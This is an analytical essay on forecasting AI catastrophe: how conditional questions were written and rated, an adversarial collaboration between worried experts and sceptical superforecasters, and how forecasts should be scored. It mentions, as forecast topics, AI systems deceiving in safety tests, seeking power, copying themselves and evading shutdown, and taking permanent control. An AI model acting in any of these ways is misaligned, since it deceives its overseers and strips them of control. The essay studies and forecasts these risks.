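Many of the questions join several conditions with AND or OR. Using AND narrows the event, which is useful when each condition alone is a weak sign. For example, one question combines high spending on AI, which means little by itself, with expert agreement that alignment is very hard and little attention from politicians. When a strong sign could take several forms, OR broadens the event to include them. Ten of the 25 questions about alignment combined themes in a way that no question on the forecasting platforms did, and eight of those ten used AND.

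CX's idea for 2030 became a question about "administrative disempowerment", which resolves yes if AI systems do any of the following five things in one country by 2030. The last column lists the real cases that the writers gave for scale.

| What AI systems do | How many people | For how long | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cut people off from their money | 1% of the population, or assets worth 0.5% of GDP | A year | UK banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019/20 over possible financial crime |
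| Stop citizens voting in a democracy's national election | 5% of those of voting age | One election | About 2.5% of voting-age Americans can't vote because of a felony conviction |
| Restrict movement, such as by flight bans | More than 3% of residents | Three months | 81,000 people were on the US No Fly List in 2016 |
| Restrict access to the internet, or to legal parts of it | More than 10% of the population | Three months | None given |
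| Legally bar people from certain housing or jobs | More than 5% of citizens | A year | About 0.2% of Americans are on a sex offender registry |

The numbers make the question checkable, but the five conditions are not equally hard to meet. The British account freezes would already affect about 1.2% of the population if each account belonged to a different person. The main requirements they don't meet are that AI be responsible and that the freeze last a year. The movement condition requires restrictions on more than a hundred times as many people as are on the No Fly List. The internet condition may be the easiest to meet by accident. If a law made websites use AI to estimate visitors' ages and turn away children, more than 10% of a country's population might lose access to some legal part of the internet for three months. The question would then resolve yes, though hardly anyone would call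 the law a step toward extinction. The question could also produce a false negative if AI systems wrongly cut off a tenth of the population from welfare payments or medical care, because neither is on the list.

A bigger loss is that the finished question omits two of CX's conditions, significant harm and an insufficient response. This matters because people disagree about whether a warning should raise or lower P(U). When the Forecasting Research Institute summarised the study on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader asked why the experts thought extinction more than twice as likely with this event as without it, when a scare might lead governments to take the danger seriously. The institute replied that only four to six experts had rated each question, and that those experts might expect this kind of event to provoke little reaction. In another of the institute's projects, similarly worried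 participants said that a series of AI disasters with many deaths would lower their P(U). A "yes" would have been much easier to interpret if the question had kept CX's condition about the response.

Other questions have similar gaps. One is whether countries will bring AI into their nuclear launch process, but it can also resolve yes if nuclear experts are worried about AI and the US government spends at least 0.1% of GDP on it, even if AI plays no part in launches. Another is whether developers will try to disable an AI system that cost at least $5 million *after* it shows "power-seeking" behaviour, such as hacking or manipulating people. The expert had talked about conflicts that *cause* a shutdown, but this question might resolve yes if a company retired an old model for ordinary commercial reasons and the model had once hacked something.

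Where the writers couldn't find anything to count, they used judges, usually a panel of experts. One question resolves yes if the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says he is at least 90% sure that a kind of AI he has defined exists. His answer can be checked, but a forecaster has to predict Carlsmith's opinion as well as how AI will develop.

### Rating the questions

Each forecaster would have needed 25 hours to spend twenty minutes on each of the 75 questions, so McCaslin and colleagues filtered the questions first. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, estimating P(c) and P(U|c). The experts were too busy, so five of the institute's staff and collaborators who knew the experts' views well ranked the questions as they thought the experts would.

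The main survey used thirteen questions. Eleven came from the interviews, including two picked at random from the bottom half of both rankings to check the filter. The other two were popular questions from Metaculus. The same eight superforecasters spent about twenty minutes on each question. All of them had already debated AI risk at length with worried experts in the project that the next section describes. Eleven experts also took part, each rating three or six questions chosen at random.

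The survey checked that each forecaster's P(U|c) was no higher than P(U)/P(c). If the numbers broke this rule, the survey asked for new ones, and the researchers followed up on any that were still inconsistent at the end. Forecasters often broke the rule at first, even though they were selected for skill with probabilities. The check can show that a conditional forecast is possible, but not whether it is any good.

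The filter worked badly. For the 2030 questions, the correlation between the superforecasters' one-minute and twenty-minute VOIs was only 0.03. Everyone who rated the question about revenue from deep learning (the technique behind most modern AI) gave it a VOI of zero in the quick round, but it came second among the 2030 questions in the slow one. The correlation for later questions was 0.99, probably largely because one person gave the same question a huge VOI both times.

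The stand-ins did worse. Their rankings of the 2030 questions ran opposite to the experts' own ratings, and the experts rated one of the two questions picked at random from the bottom half second. McCaslin and colleagues conclude that these experts might have rated many of the discarded 2030 questions higher than the ones that were kept.

### How the questions scored

To find out whether the interviews were worth the effort, McCaslin and colleagues also had the superforecasters rate eight more platform questions and two more interview questions in a follow-up survey. They had chosen the platform questions mainly because many people had forecast on them. The table gives the average POM for some of the 23 questions.

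| Question | From | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI kills over a million people unintentionally and the response is ineffective, by 2050 | Interview | 6.34% | not asked |
| Administrative disempowerment, by 2030 | Interview | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Deep-learning revenue doubles every two years to 2030 | Interview | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers disable an AI after power-seeking behaviour, by 2050 | Interview | 1.59% | 3.00% |
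| Extinction-level pathogens become feasible, by 2030 | Interview | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| High AI spending, hard alignment, little political interest, by 2070 | Interview | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No aligned AGI by 2070 | Interview | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| OpenAI says it has solved the alignment of superintelligence, by mid-2027 | Platform | 0.28% | not asked |
| A machine outscores graduate students in a general exam, before 2040 | Platform | 0.14% | 4.19% |
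| AI buys goods and services autonomously, by 2030 | Interview | 0.02% | 0.98% |

For the superforecasters, the interview questions resolving by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions for the same period (p = 0.025, so a gap this large would rarely arise by chance). The interview questions for 2050 to 2070 were eleven times as informative, but with so few questions and raters this difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.10).

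Despite the ninefold difference, the interview questions for 2030 still had a small average POM, about 1.2%. The answer to a typical one would therefore remove roughly an eightieth of a superforecaster's uncertainty about extinction.

One superforecaster's answers put administrative disempowerment first among the 2030 questions. This person put P(U) at 0.1% and gave administrative disempowerment a 0.5% chance, but said that its happening would raise P(U) to 10%. Half of this person's P(U) therefore came from worlds in which the event happens, and the resulting POM was 25%. Three of the other seven wouldn't have changed their P(U), and one would have lowered it. Without the outlier, the question's average POM falls from 3.55% to about 0.5%, below four of the other interview questions for 2030.

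The question about a million deaths also owed its score to one strong opinion, and it had not passed the filter. The filter ranked questions by their median rating, but the final results use the mean, which a single enthusiast can move far more. McCaslin and colleagues defend the mean because an outlier in a group of eight may represent a real faction in a larger population. That is reasonable if the aim is to avoid missing a good question, but it makes the exact order of the questions nearly meaningless. No difference between any two questions was statistically significant.

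The interview questions' advantage over the platform questions is more robust than the order. If we replace the score for administrative disempowerment with the other seven people's average, the interview questions for 2030 are still about six times as informative as the platform ones. If we leave out the question about a million deaths, the ratio for later dates drops from eleven to a little under five.

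A more serious objection is that the two sets of questions were chosen differently. People on forecasting platforms pick questions because they are interesting or fun, and nobody had designed the platform questions to bear on extinction. Two of them, whether a language model would beat a top grandmaster at chess and whether AI would generate a full-length film, scored 0.00%. Most of the interview questions had passed a filter for VOI, run partly by the same eight people who later judged them. The two interview questions picked at random from the bottom half scored 0.02% and 0.26% with the superforecasters, much like the platform questions. The study therefore supports interviewing experts and then selecting strictly among the resulting questions, but it provides little evidence about the average question that an interview produces.

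The experts, however, ranked a platform question third out of thirteen. They rated only two platform questions, too few for a comparison like the one above, but the nine-to-one advantage was found only among eight sceptical superforecasters and may not hold for anyone else.

The experts also found the later questions far more informative than those for 2030, with an average POM of 5.9% against 0.63% (p = 0.043). The superforecasters found the two sets almost equally informative. The experts' result complicates judging forecasters by nearer questions, since the people who worry most about AI expect most of the informative events to come after 2030.

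The top 2030 question for both groups and each group's top question overall came from CX. With samples this small, that could be luck. It could also mean that good questions depend less on the interview method than on who is interviewed, in which case 24 interviews may have been an inefficient way to find the right person.

### Putting the answers together

The forecasters had rated each question separately, which doesn't make a tree, so seven of the superforecasters then considered four of the best questions together: administrative disempowerment, extinction-level pathogens, a million deaths, and power-seeking behaviour. Four yes-or-no questions have sixteen possible combinations of answers, and the forecasters gave each combination a probability and a P(U). The probabilities of the combinations had to add up to 100%. The forecasters could see the P(U) that their answers implied and revise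 them.

On average, they would multiply P(U) by 10.7 if all four events happened and by 0.3 if none did. Starting from 0.94%, P(U) would rise to about 10% or fall to about 0.3%. In a simplified version with two of the questions, they gave a 2.8% chance both that extinction-level pathogens would become feasible and that AI would kill a million people, in which case P(U) would be 6.2%.

In the main survey, in July 2023, the superforecasters' average P(U) was 0.25%. By the time of this exercise, in early 2024, one of them had gone from 0.1% to 0.4% and another from 1% to 4.2%, before any of the four questions had an answer. The other five hadn't changed theirs. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the news of those months or the effort of thinking through the scenarios could be responsible.

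### Cheaper ways to get questions

The process took more than 20 interviews, a writing team and over four hours of each superforecaster's time for the main survey alone. Experts enjoyed the interviews, and many said the format made them think in new ways, but they were much less keen on rating questions afterwards. In future, McCaslin and colleagues would ask for fewer events and write up only one or two questions per interview. They expect the full version to be worth the money only for especially important topics.

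The interviews did bring out subjects that the platforms covered less. Alignment and concrete harms from AI each made up 20% of the topics in the interview questions, compared with 12% and 7% on the platforms. One researcher compared 31 of the experts' ideas about alignment with existing questions and judged 17 mostly or wholly new. This was one person's opinion, and she had helped produce the questions, but the difference in topics makes it believable.

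Metaculus involved experts in a different way in its AI Pathways workshop, where it worked with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI. They wrote four scenarios for 2030, which differed in how suddenly AI advanced and how far companies and countries cooperated, and then asked experts which developments would push the world toward each. Unlike a conditional tree, this method doesn't require anyone to start from a probability of extinction, which many of the interviewees had been hesitant to give.

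McCaslin and colleagues also proposed using language models to write and filter questions. The CruxBench test in the previous section shows that models can do part of this job, but it covered subjects where prices and outcomes soon gave feedback. An interviewer asking about extinction has to draw out a view the expert may never have put into words, and the writer then has to make it checkable without changing its meaning. People find this hard too, as the missing condition in CX's question shows.

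### What has happened to the questions

In August 2024, McCaslin and colleagues opened a series on Metaculus with the ultimate question (U), four of the most informative indicators, and four pairs of conditional questions, one pair linking each indicator to extinction. *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall* (lbiii, 2024) asks U with the study's threshold of 5,000 people, and 76 forecasters had answered it by October 2025. Three of the indicator questions, all by Metaculus, are *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?*, *Between 2023 and 2030, will revenue from deep learning double* (2024), and *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down*.

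| Question | Superforecasters in the study | Experts in the study | Metaculus | Number of Metaculus forecasters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI-caused extinction by 2100 | 0.25% | 17% | 2% | 76 (October 2025) |
| Administrative disempowerment by 2030 | 16% | 37% | 7.9% | 16 (January 2025) |
| Deep-learning revenue doubles every two years to 2030 | 33% | 17% | 40% | 29 (September 2025) |
| AI shut down after power-seeking behaviour by 2050 | 38% | 54% | 70% | 12 (October 2024) |

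These crowds are small, and their forecasts can jump. The revenue forecast had moved 21 percentage points in one week. The Metaculus forecast for extinction lies between those of the study's two groups, though much nearer to the superforecasters'.

The fourth indicator changed when it was posted on Metaculus. The study had asked whether AI would kill a million people *and* the response would be ineffective, to which superforecasters gave 6%. Metaculus' *If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people* (2024) asks only whether the response would be insufficient if the deaths occurred. The forecast was 69% in December 2024 and had risen to 80% by October 2025. Because the 80% assumes the deaths have occurred, comparing it with the 6% would wrongly suggest that forecasters had become much more alarmed.

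The revenue question can't have resolved yes by late 2026, because it needs figures up to 2030. Revenue has to at least double over every two-year period from 2023, which at a steady pace means growing by 41% a year and ending up about eleven times as large. *Between 2023 and 2030, will revenue from deep learning double*, a question on the play-money betting site Manifold, names three market research firms and resolves yes if any one of them supports a "yes", even if the other two disagree. That makes a false positive more likely, because one firm's generous estimate would be enough.

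The 2030 question about deceptive AI may already have met its criteria, depending on how literally we read them. The study's short summary describes a costly incident after which experts or developers conclude that a leading company's AI behaved deceptively. But one of the three ways to resolve the question yes requires only a public report by a top AI company that one of its most advanced systems engaged in "deceptive" behaviour or something equivalent. AI companies now publish safety reports on new models, and some describe deception in tests. A strict reader could say that these reports resolve the question. Someone else could reply that tests don't count, because the expert's original idea was of a deployed system doing something bad that turns out not to be a mistake. Superforecasters gave the question a 32% chance and experts 66%, and part of that gap may come from which version they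 had in mind. The question isn't among the four indicators in the public series, where a moderator would eventually have to decide how it resolved.

The question on administrative disempowerment could in principle resolve at any time, but attributing the disempowerment to an AI system will be hard. Banks, border agencies and websites already use software to decide whom to block, and the criteria don't specify how much of the decision an AI system has to make before it counts as "responsible".

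McCaslin and colleagues worried that questions this long and technical would be less fun to forecast and attract fewer people. The figures so far support this. The most popular AI question they took from Manifold, about generating a film, had 1,023 traders. *Conditional on the following events*, a Manifold question about how each of the four indicators would change the chance of extinction, had two traders.

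## Finding questions that divide worried experts from sceptical forecasters

The eight superforecasters who rated McCaslin and colleagues' questions had already spent two months arguing about AI. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues brought together eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics, and asked them to find questions resolving by 2030 that would change their minds about the catastrophe. The project was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents try to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would persuade them. The results came out in March 2024, and *Risk Analysis* published a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in 2025.

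In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters often agreed about the near future of AI but not about extinction. The organisers considered four explanations. The two sides might not have understood each other's arguments. They might expect different things to happen by 2030, or they might expect the same things until then and differ only about later in the century. Or they might disagree about broader matters than AI, such as what counts as good evidence.

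### The participants and their task

All the sceptics had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament, and had impressed the organisers or other participants with their reasoning. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. For the worried group, the organisers began with recommendations from Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the project, then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. They expected these people to put the risk above 10%. Several members of the worried group also had strong records on short-run questions, so the two groups were not simply skilled forecasters on one side and people who knew about AI on the other.

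The ultimate question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. That meant either extinction or a collapse in which the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. (Even a patient scorekeeper would struggle with the second part.)

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. They read background material, argued on a private forum and had a one-to-one video call with an opponent every two weeks. On the calls, each had to summarise the other's position before they looked for cruxes together. Participants and organisers produced about 250 ideas, and the organisers turned 33 of them into questions for quick forecasts of about ten minutes. They also asked participants to spend about an hour on each of four more carefully written questions, some of which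 repeated the quick ones.

### What two months of argument changed

The median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics and fell from 25% to 20% among the worried participants. Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them. Six worried participants lowered theirs and none raised them. That looks more like persuasion, but three of the six credited the political response to AI that spring, after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model. One of the three had gone from 60% to 30%, partly for that reason.

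These changes also cast doubt on the conditional forecasts. Worried participants had often said that new AI policies would hardly affect their P(U), yet some changed it substantially when politicians merely started paying attention. People seem to be unreliable judges of what will change their forecasts, although this isn't a strict test because the questions were about particular policies.

Opponents in other fields don't often change each other's minds either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34% said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated.

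Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the deadlock. At the end, Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the best arguments on both sides, and each group described its opponents' case much as the opponents did. But the sceptics' version of the worried case left out the first argument on the worried group's own list, that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. Alex Lawsen, a participant, pointed out this important omission in the comments on *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, a summary by Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues (2024).

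That argument is close to the centre of the dispute. A typical sceptic lists the steps that lead to extinction, gives each a probability and multiplies them to get a very small number. A typical worried participant does the same with the steps that lead to survival. A worried participant under the alias Teshi described this difference on the forum, so the sceptics could have known about it, but people can recite most of an opponent's arguments and still miss the most important one.

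### What 2030 could settle

The table gives the median answers to seven of the questions. Each number is a separate median, so the numbers in a row may not match any one person's views.

| Event by 2030 | Chance: worried | Chance: sceptics | Worried P(U) if yes / if no | Sceptics' P(U) if yes / if no |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluators conclude that AI can replicate, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.10% |
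| US requires testing of AI before deployment | 80% | 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Two major powers at war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% / 18.9% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their P(U) | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
| AI writes 10,000 lines of bug-free code reliably | 65% | 70% | 25% / 16% | 0.12% / 0.12% |
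| AI solves one of a list of famous open problems in mathematics | 10% | 20% | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.10% |

The question about evaluators was most often the best convergent crux, meaning the question expected to shrink a pair's disagreement most. It names ARC Evals, now called METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a worried participant, 49 had one of the two versions of this question as their best crux. The next most frequent question was best for only seven pairs.

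Even so, it would settle very little. For the pair with the median result, Blake and Yael, the numbers are:

- Blake, a sceptic, puts P(U) at 0.20% and gives the event a 15% chance. A "yes" would take P(U) to 0.22% and a "no" to 0.196%.
- Yael, who is worried, puts P(U) at 22.9% and gives the event a 31.5% chance. A "yes" would take P(U) to 30.5% and a "no" to 19.4%.

Their gap is now 22.7 percentage points. It would grow to about 30 if the answer were yes and shrink to about 19 if it were no. Using a pooled probability of 22% for a "yes", Rosenberg and colleagues report an expected gap of 21.48 points, a reduction of about 5%. (The 5% is right for their logarithmic measure of disagreement, and they appear to have then taken it off the 22.7 points. In plain percentage points, the pair's forecasts give an expected gap of about 21.7.)

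All of the narrowing comes from Yael becoming less worried if evaluators find nothing. Yael has no reason to expect the gap to narrow, because with Yael's 31.5% chance of a "yes", the expected gap is 22.7 points, the same as today. The expected gap falls only under the pooled probability, which gives some weight to Blake's view that a "yes" is less likely.

A question would close most of a gap like this only if the two sides disagreed about the answer but agreed about what it would imply about the risk, as Alice and Bob did about explosive economic growth. The two groups do disagree about whether the event in the question about evaluators will happen, with medians of 25% and 1%. But if it happened, the median P(U) would still be 25% in one group and 1% in the other, so most of the disagreement is about whether such abilities would lead to a catastrophe.

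The same question is much better for scoring than for persuading. Comparing the two groups' medians, a yes would favour the worried group by a Bayes factor of 25, while a no would favour the sceptics by a factor of 1.3. The question about mandatory testing also separates the groups well, by 8 to 1 or 4.5 to 1 depending on the answer, but the median person in each group thought it had no bearing on P(U). Five other questions also had no bearing on P(U) for the median person in either group, including whether the US economy would grow by an average of 4% a year. A scorekeeper could use the mandatory testing question to learn who understands American politics, but would then have to argue that this is evidence about extinction.

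The most informative question for each group was whether its own side would change its mind, meaning superforecasters for the sceptics and alignment researchers for the worried participants. If alignment researchers changed their minds, the median worried participant's forecast would fall to 6%, and if they didn't, it would rise to 32%. The median sceptic's forecast wouldn't move either way. That made this the most divergent question in the study, expected to widen the median pair's disagreement by 10%. Such questions are weak tests of a forecaster, because someone can score well on them by knowing their friends.

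The sceptics cared most about the questions on peers, followed by those on lethal technologies and on AI interfering in an election or being shut down for seeking power. The worried group cared about war, the evaluators' findings and progress in alignment. Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that any one of the near-term cruxes could explain about 5–10% of the disagreement. As far as the study can show, knowing all the answers in 2030 would leave most of the disagreement unresolved.

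### What happens after powerful AI

Much of the dispute is about what happens after AI becomes very capable, which both groups expect. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%. But the groups disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The worried group's median answer was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450, and three of the eleven sceptics said "never".

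The sceptics had several reasons for expecting such a long delay. The last few percent of tasks may be the hardest, as makers of self-driving cars have found. Robots may improve more slowly than software, and developers may run out of text to train on. People may also choose not to use what they have built. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely deployed, compared with 4% in the worried group. The worried participants replied that human-level AI would speed up AI research itself, and that a system could act in the physical world through people and computer networks, without robots.

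They also disagreed about how society would respond. Sceptics thought the danger would become visible early and that good but imperfect safeguards would be enough. Worried participants expected competition to make AI companies careless. This disagreement came from a deeper one about what goals advanced AI would pursue. The worried group relied on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that systems with very different goals would have the same reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Sceptics accepted that this could happen, but saw no evidence that it was likely.

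Some of these claims could have led to better questions. In follow-up interviews, two sceptics said they would change their views on AI progress if AI could learn from sensory data the way humans do. Such learning is observable, at least in principle, but the study had no question about it.

The groups gave much more similar forecasts when Rosenberg and colleagues extended the period to a thousand years and included less extreme outcomes. The question was whether AI would cause extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10.

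| When one of the bad outcomes first happens | Worried | Sceptics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

These are also separate medians, so the columns don't add up to 100%. Over the whole period, the worried group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%. The sceptics spread their probability over centuries, while the worried group put nearly all of theirs before 2100.

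The similar totals make the groups seem closer than they are. For the period before 2100, the worried group's medians for the different kinds of extinction add up to about 15.5%, nearly half of their 35%. The sceptics' medians add up to 0.06%, less than a hundredth of their 7.6%. The sceptics were more pessimistic about one outcome, a large fall in well-being because people misuse AI, which they put at 4% against the worried group's 2%. Both groups see a substantial chance that AI will do serious harm at some point, but they have different harms in mind, and each thinks it more likely that none of these outcomes will happen. Also, nobody can use a forecast for the year 3023 to decide whom to trust now.

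### What the definitions left out

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that the definition of existential catastrophe covered, by his estimate, only about a quarter of the catastrophes he expected from AI taking over. In many of the others, AI systems take permanent control while the economy booms and a fair number of humans stay alive. The ultimate question then resolves "no", because output never collapses and the population never falls below a million.

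If the worried participants shared his expectations, their 20% understates how badly they think things will go. The definition could also have distorted the search for cruxes, since a question whose answer helps predict a loss of control would score poorly if losing control doesn't count as the catastrophe.

Josh Rosenberg replied that advisers from the worried side had accepted the definition. He added that the groups had still disagreed about a less extreme outcome, the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, with medians of 32% for the worried group and 1% for the sceptics. The ratio between the medians is smaller for this outcome than for the original one (32 rather than 167), but the difference is larger (31 percentage points rather than 20). The less extreme outcome also excludes cases in which AI takes control without killing many people.

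The question about displacement has the opposite problem, because it includes outcomes that many people would welcome. Humans might willingly defer to AI advisers that serve their interests, or gradually merge with machines. Some participants said they didn't see displacement as necessarily bad. Rosenberg agreed that the question was imperfect and said he wished the study had asked directly about superintelligent abilities. The wording alone probably doesn't explain a gap of four centuries, but 2045 and 2450 shouldn't be read as forecasts of the same well-defined event.

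### Why the groups stayed apart

Poor questions are part of the explanation. Ten minutes is little time to work out how an event would affect the chance of human extinction, and the answers could be unstable. One question was about two AI disasters, the second deadlier or costlier than the first. In the quick round, the median worried participant would have put P(U) at 37% if this happened. After about an hour's work on the same question, the median was 17%, below the group's starting point, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. There were also so few participants that most of the differences between questions could be due to chance.

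A conditional forecast can't exceed P(U)/P(c) however the question is worded, so nobody can honestly promise that a question will convert many sceptics. The cap doesn't prevent scoring, though, because a sceptic with a tiny P(U) can still make bold forecasts about 2030 and be badly wrong.

Rosenberg and colleagues found signs of a wider difference in worldview. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many untested steps. Worried participants started from the observation that many species died out after humans arrived, and they were more willing to follow a theoretical argument to its conclusion. Ted Sanders, one of the two domain experts in the sceptical group, suggested a simpler explanation. Anyone who predicts a break with history has to supply a theory of why it will happen, while their opponents can just point to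 the past. On his account, the worried group relied on long arguments because of the position they were defending, not necessarily because they had a general taste for theory.

This could be tested. David Mathers, a superforecaster who had worked on the 2022 tournament, asked whether the worried participants also trust such arguments on other subjects. He saw a risk of special pleading if they trust them only on AI. If they trust them generally, their record on those other subjects would be evidence about the method behind their P(U). Some of that evidence would arrive long before 2100, but the study didn't collect it.

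Social influence is harder to separate from good reasoning. Both groups treated their peers' opinions as important, possibly out of deference. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants would see a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of new evidence. The forecasts fit both explanations. The organisers also noticed that sceptics met more deadlines and worked longer on each question, and wondered whether personality played a part, but nobody tested for it.

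How the organisers chose the participants affects what can be concluded from the deadlock. Mathers argued that when a complicated argument fails to persuade careful people with good track records, its supporters should trust it less. Lawsen answered that the organisers had picked the participants because they were sceptical. Sanders thought the sceptics' failure to change their forecasts was still some evidence, since any who discovered holes in their own thinking could have raised their forecasts by a few points. He is right, but this is much weaker evidence than if the superforecasters had been a random sample. The 0.12% and the 20% come from two groups chosen for being far apart, so they shouldn't be quoted as what superforecasters and AI experts in general believe.

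However, selection doesn't explain the pattern in the conditional forecasts. People chosen for their opposing views on extinction could still have agreed about what it would imply if evaluators found something dangerous, but they didn't. This suggests that they disagree about the later steps and about which arguments can support them.

### The main question in late 2026

The question about evaluators stays open until the end of 2030. When ARC Evals tested GPT-4 and Claude, an early model from Anthropic, the answer was clearly no. Beth Barnes wrote in *More information about the dangerous capability evaluations* that the systems of the time weren't capable enough to pose very large risks, but that this could change quickly.

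The question resolves "yes" only if METR or a similar project concludes that leading models have shown, in the real world or a close simulation, that they can make detailed, workable plans for copying themselves, obtain the resources they need, and resist being shut down outside a controlled environment. Evaluators have since reported that models increasingly succeed at parts of this task. Success on separate parts isn't enough, and on a strict reading the question remains unresolved in late 2026.

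The criteria are uneven. The first ability requires only a plan, which is a low bar for current models. The third could mean anything from keeping spare copies with several cloud companies to surviving a determined government search. Even a real escape wouldn't settle the question by itself, because the criteria require an evaluator's conclusion. If evaluators disagreed, a panel would have to work out what most of them believed.

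## Scoring the answers, and how many are needed

The questions that worried participants and sceptics argued over should have answers by the end of 2030, and someone will then have to use them to judge the forecasters. A Brier or logarithmic score takes only seconds to calculate, but making the scores comparable takes more care. A difference between two scores also means little until there are more questions than most organisers can supply.

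### Making scores comparable

Ideally, everyone answers every question. People who choose their own questions can look more or less expert depending on what they choose, as *An IRT forecasting model* points out. Suppose A gets a Brier score of 0.60 on a hard question and 0.20 on an easier one. B skips the hard question but gets 0.30 on the easier one and 0.10 on a third that A didn't answer. B's average is 0.20 and A's is 0.40, so B looks twice as good, although A did better on the only question they both answered.

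If some answers are missing, the scorer has to adjust for the difficulty of the questions. One method, *two-way fixed effects*, treats each score as the sum of a number for the forecaster and a number for the question, then finds the numbers that fit best. Here it would put A ahead by 0.10, based entirely on the shared question, because there are no other scores for estimating how hard the remaining two were.

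ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's running comparison of AI and human forecasters, measures difficulty another way. *The copier line* explains that for questions taken from prediction markets, it uses the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. This works only where there is a reliable market. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) adds that superforecasters answered one fixed set of questions in mid-2024, while AI systems have since answered different ones, so the comparison is partly extrapolated. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and has an interest in the result, but the point is sound.

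Forecasters also shouldn't see a respected crowd's forecasts before they answer. When ForecastBench's managers gave GPT-4.5 the market forecasts, the model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market's. Forecasters who copy a good crowd will score well, but their score is no evidence of their own reasoning. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, suggest measuring how much a forecaster improves on the crowd instead.

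Forecasters can also be compared with two simple baselines, one predicting no change and the other extending the recent trend. To give probabilities, each baseline needs a margin of error, which can be estimated from its past errors. Both are surprisingly hard to beat. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risks, individual forecasters failed to beat either baseline on the 38 questions that had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* explains that many of those questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly.

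If most of the questions are about dramatic events, a sceptic can get an excellent score by predicting that nothing unusual will happen, and the no-change baseline, which uses no knowledge of AI, will get the same score. If most are about benchmarks that AI systems are rapidly mastering, a worried forecaster can do well by extrapolating the trend. Neither score supports the reasoning that leads to either forecaster's P(U).

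Even a change in how organisers present scores can distort incentives. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (2026), introduced the Brier Index, which is (1 − √Brier score) × 100%, with the Brier score on its 0-to-1 scale. They wrote that the Index was strictly proper because it ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score, but the Forecasting Research Institute published a correction after a reader objected. On a single question, the Index equals the probability the forecaster gave to the true answer, so it rewards exaggeration, as in the earlier example. The Index is fine for display, but prizes should depend on the Brier score.

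### Deciding what happened, and when

Metaculus annuls about 8% of its questions because of ambiguity or other problems, according to FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale*. Organisers usually deal with this by reserving the final decision on how questions resolve. The rules of a 2025 tournament that Metaculus ran with RAND, for example, give Metaculus discretion over resolutions and exclude ambiguous or annulled questions from the scoring.

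That may be enough for a prize contest, but annulling ambiguous questions can bias the scores when the subject is AI risk. The ambiguous cases will often be those in which something alarming partly happened, such as a model deceiving people in a test but not in ordinary use. Dropping all of these would leave mostly clear noes, which favour the sceptics, while counting them all as yeses would favour the more worried forecasters. So before anyone forecasts, the organisers should specify who the judges are, what evidence they may use, and what happens if they disagree. Where two readings of the criteria are still defensible, the organisers could publish the scores under both.

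The date of scoring can bias the result even more. A question about whether something will happen before 2031 can resolve yes as soon as it happens, but can't resolve no until the end of 2030. Suppose A gives each of twenty independent events a 50% chance of happening by then, and B gives each 10%. By 2028, four have happened. If we score only the resolved questions, which are all yeses, the Bayes factor is 5⁴, or 625 to 1 in favour of A. If the other sixteen events never happen, each favours B by a factor of 0.9/0.5, and the final result is about 19 to 1 in favour of B. Organisers who want an interim result should ask forecasters for separate probabilities that each event will happen by the end of 2028, or wait until all the questions resolve.

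A similar mistake is likely after any real AI disaster. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) describes the *forecaster's dilemma*, in which forecasts get widespread attention only when something extreme happens, as after the 2008 financial crisis. Journalists would look up who had predicted the disaster and pay less attention to how many other disasters those people had predicted. Forecasters who are scored only on events that occurred do best by predicting everything.

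### The branches nobody can score

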